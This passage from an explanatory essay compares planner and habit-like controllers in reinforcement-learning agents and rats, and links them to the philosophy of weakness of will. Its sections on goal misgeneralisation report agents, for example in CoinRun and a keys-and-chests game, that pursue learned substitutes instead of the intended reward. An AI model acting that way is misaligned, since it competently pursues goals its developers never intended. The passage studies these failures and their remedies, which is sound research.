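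But conflicts are unlikely to be independent. An agent that enters an unfamiliar situation often stays there for a while, so its conflicts may come in runs, with long stretches of agreement between them. Most conflicts also do little harm, because the agent may follow the better recommendation or be able to undo its mistake. The last column of the table assumes that conflicts are independent, that the agent follows the worse recommendation in half of them, and that one decision in a hundred is irreversible.

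| Decisions in the task | At least one conflict, if independent | At least one conflict, if in runs of 100 | At least one wrong and irreversible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 10% | 5% |
| 10,000 | almost certain | 63% | 39% |

These rates are invented, but they show that a conflict somewhere in a long task can be almost certain while serious harm is still fairly unlikely. They also show how the risk grows with task length.

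Learning from a mistake can't fix an irreversible choice. Suppose the rat's cage has a hatch that opens onto a long drop. The rat has seen a pellet fall through, so the planner values the hatch at 0. The rat has never used the hatch, so its cached value is still the initial 0.5, above the crumb's 0.4. If the cache controls the choice, the rat goes through the hatch and finds nothing. With α = 0.5, the cached value falls to 0.25, low enough to end the conflict, but the rat is now outside the cage and will never face that choice again.

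Better arbitration between the controllers could prevent this. Daw and colleagues describe a scheme in which the agent compares uncertainties at each stage of its search to decide whether to look further ahead or use cached values. A designer could add a rule requiring the agent to search further if the controllers disagree before an irreversible action. The agent would have to run both controllers and recognise that the action was irreversible, which requires a reasonably good model. The rule would not help if both controllers made the same mistake, as they did in the corridor where all the rooms looked alike, because no disagreement would trigger the search.

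### When training stops

Developers often stop updating an agent's weights, the adjustable numbers in its networks, when they release it. This effectively sets the step size to 0, so any remaining disagreement becomes permanent.

Suppose a developer trains an artificial version of the rat on the crumb task and stops after two tries of each route, when the cache still favours the crumb and the planner favours the lever. This conflict is transient by definition, because one more round of learning would end it, but it remains in the agent because training has stopped.

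Stopping a little later would end the choice conflict but leave some of its effect on behaviour. After three tries, the cache values the lever at 0.45 and the crumb at 0.35. If the agent chooses with probabilities based on these values, with β = 3 as before, it takes the lever 57% of the time. With the planner's values of 0.9 and 0.4, it would take the lever 82% of the time.

Replay before release would reduce the problem. With a good model, the agent could rehearse both routes until its controllers agreed, and fixing the weights would then do little harm in familiar situations. An agent with fixed weights may still keep notes or read instructions, which can help it adapt but can also create new conflicts. If the agent reads that the lever is broken, a planner that uses the note will switch to the crumb, while a cache that favours the lever can't change.

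### What an early conflict leaves behind

The controller in charge affects what the agent experiences next, as when the cache kept the rat out of the tunnel. An early conflict might still affect the agent's behavior after it has tried everything, because what it learns first can affect what it learns later.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this effect of order. They trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Some agents were then trained for a second stage on a different target. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. The researchers then put two objects at a time in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, testing each of 276 pairs 100 times.

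Agents still valued features of their first target after the second stage, even when those features no longer earned a reward. If the two targets shared a feature, agents came to value it more and learned less about the new feature. As a result, reversing the order of the stages could significantly change an agent's final preferences.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent values an object by adding a number for its colour to a number for its shape, both starting at 0. Training changes both numbers equally until the target is worth 1. After training on a red cross, red and cross are each worth 0.5. A red ring is then worth 0.5 because it is red, so training on it adds only 0.25 to red and 0.25 to ring. If the agent had trained on the red ring alone, ring would have reached 0.5.

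| Feature | Red cross, then red ring | Red ring, then red cross | Endless alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Cross | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Ring | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

When offered a black cross and a black ring, an agent trained in the first order prefers the cross, and one trained in the second order prefers the ring. The effect disappears if training keeps alternating between the two targets (last column). Replay that mixes old and new experience could also remove it. A table with a separate entry for every object would avoid the effect.

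Brown and Young chose the order of training in their experiment. An agent's early conflicts might have a similar effect if they determined which objects it pursued first, but the experiment did not test this. Early indecision may also be useful. Dolan and Dayan report that rats that hesitate and look around more at junctions are better learners, but this is only a correlation, and better learners may simply hesitate more.

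### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Longer and more varied tasks also lead agents into situations that their training did not cover, where even a well-trained agent can go wrong. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles.

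They call this goal misgeneralisation: the agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward it trained on. Their formal definition requires that the agent earns little reward there and that its behaviour, τ, on average satisfies

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the behaviour given an agent pursuing some reward, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is its probability given a policy that isn't pursuing anything. An agent that keeps bumping into a wall might fail this test, while one that runs skilfully to the wrong place should pass it.

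More training of the same kind may not help, because it may not distinguish the two goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI trained on labels that are always correct. It may learn to predict the correct label or the label that a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they differ on adversarial code, where the engineer would be wrong. In principle, a planner could learn one of these goals and a cache the other, and their conflict would appear only on such code.

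A single controller that generalises badly would explain most of the evidence more simply. Nothing in the CoinRun agent's behaviour suggests that another part of it favoured the coin. The formal definition refers only to behaviour, so it can't show whether an agent has one controller or two. Brown and Young gave each object a single score for each agent, and these scores correctly predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. This suggests one fairly consistent set of preferences, but it does not rule out two controllers, because an agent that always used the same weighted average of two sets of values would also behave consistently.

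Langosco and colleagues did find one difference inside an agent. Their agents had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated how much reward would follow. Both learned from the same reward, but in CoinRun they learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor learned to move right, while the critic learned to value a particular location. This comes close to the kind of conflict at issue here, but neither part was a planner, and the critic only helps to train the actor, which chooses alone after training. The difference would matter more in an agent like TD-MPC2, whose planner uses learned values to compare plans.

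In another of their experiments, the agent seems to have relied on something more like an outdated cached value. Opening a chest earned a reward and used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. A planner with an accurate model of the rules would have assigned no value to the extra keys. If the agent had also had such a planner, the planner would have conflicted with the learned policy.

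Broader training can prevent some of these failures. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.

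The designer also has to know what to vary. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies a training method that aims to reduce regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible score, on the levels where that gap is largest. It compares agents on levels where the intended goal and a substitute call for different behaviour. Agents that did badly at the intended goal on these levels tended to do well at the substitute, although the researchers had never rewarded it. Training only on such levels also had a drawback. In the game with keys and chests, an agent with ordinary training did less well on levels with few keys and many chests, which it had never seen.

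Learning after release is another possible remedy. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved. It correctly pursued the coin, even though it received no reward information there. However, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that training and deployment inevitably differ, so failures like the one in CoinRun are "not unlikely".

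### Does a conflict have to last to be motivational?

Even if two controllers conflict for a while and this changes how the agent behaves, we might doubt that this is a conflict of motives, like that between wanting to smoke and wanting to stay healthy. Philosophers have discussed a similar question in work on weakness of will, which means acting against one's better judgment.

The traditional puzzle of weakness of will is that two plausible claims contradict each other. One is that a person who judges A better than B, and believes they are free to do A, will try to do A if they try to do either. The other is that people sometimes judge and believe this but try to do B anyway. Julia Haas proposed a solution in her 2018 paper *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* and summarised it in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a debate among several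 philosophers and psychologists.

Haas replaces the everyday idea of desire with reward and value, and argues that the mind has at least three systems for choosing actions. The deliberative system plans, the habitual system uses cached values, and a hardwired system makes us approach attractive things and withdraw from unpleasant ones. As in the model of Daw and colleagues, the system with the highest expected accuracy takes control, even if another predicts more value. If our judgments come from the deliberative system, we can judge A better but do B when another system is in control. This removes the contradiction, because the first claim holds only when the system that makes the judgment also controls the action.

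Haas's main example comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. He is lying in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that it would be better to stay in bed, but gets up and brushes them anyway. In Haas's account, his habit has been reliable for years, so it takes control even in a situation where it happens to be wrong. She points out that this kind of weakness should be curable, because he would stop after getting up once or twice and regretting it.

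In her thesis, *Weakness of Will* (2014), Haas does not require a conflict to last, and she accepts that a conflict with habit may fall short of a full struggle with temptation. The hardwired system produces more stubborn conflicts. Pigeons, for example, will keep pecking at a switch even when every peck means they get no food. This system can also cut short the search for better options. In an experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues, people planned between two and eight moves ahead and tended to ignore any sequence that began with a large loss. A person who stops searching there may never discover that the loss was worth accepting.

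Other contributors to the debate doubt that these are conflicts between valuation systems:

- Zina Ward argues that the account covers too much. Someone who sets out for a party but drives to work on autopilot is absent-minded, not weak-willed.
- Agnes Moors thinks that most such conflicts are between two goals. A smoker may want good health but also want relief from stress, and may expect a cigarette to bring relief more reliably than giving up will bring health.
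- Neil Levy suggests that the person has often changed their mind. The sight of something tempting leads them to a new judgment, and they then act on it.

Ward's objection is a serious problem for one of Haas's own examples. The neuroscientist David Redish was visiting a city where he used to live. Driving to his hosts' house, he turned towards his old home out of habit and noticed only when he reached his former street. He knew the right way, but when he turned south at the junction, he had not judged that he should turn north. In Davidson's case, by contrast, the man has the contrary judgment in mind as he gets up.

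If Moors is right, the conflicts that matter most may be between goals that a single planner has to weigh. On her view, an animal that keeps working for food it no longer wants in a devaluation test may be working for something else. If habits store no values, as Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose in *Habits without Values*, then no second valuation competes with Davidson's judgment. In *When will's wont wants wanting*, Dayan (2021) uses reinforcement learning to discuss conflicts between temptation and long-term goals, but calls these conflicts "putative".

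A more general objection is that a disagreement that evidence would settle is not a clash of aims. Two hikers who want to reach the same hut may argue about which path is shorter, but a map settles the argument without either giving up anything they wanted. On this view, a planner and a cache that would agree after a few more trials are like the hikers, while controllers with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.7 have different aims. More experience can resolve the first kind of conflict, but the second requires a change to one controller's objective.

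The objection shows that different choices do not prove different aims. But it does not show that a conflict must last to be motivational. Hunger is a motive even though it ends with a meal. A lasting conflict can also occur between controllers with the same aim. The cache with one entry for two rooms permanently disagreed with the planner, although both were estimating the same reward. A better test than how long the conflict lasts is whether the controllers would still choose differently if they had all the relevant evidence and enough memory to use it.

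Comparing the cache with a mistaken hiker is also slightly misleading. The hiker has a false belief about where a path leads, but after the pellets spoil, the cache contains only the number 0.9, not a false claim that pressing will bring good food. The number is like a belief in that evidence can correct it, and like a desire in that it moves the rat to act. Whether we call the result a conflict of motives depends partly on which resemblance we think matters more.

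Even a brief conflict may be observable. Daw and colleagues predict that activity in the brain areas linked to each controller should reflect that controller's preference, even while the other is directing behaviour. If they are right, recordings from a rat that presses for spoiled food should show, during the same few presses, one set of areas favouring the lever and another favouring the crumb.
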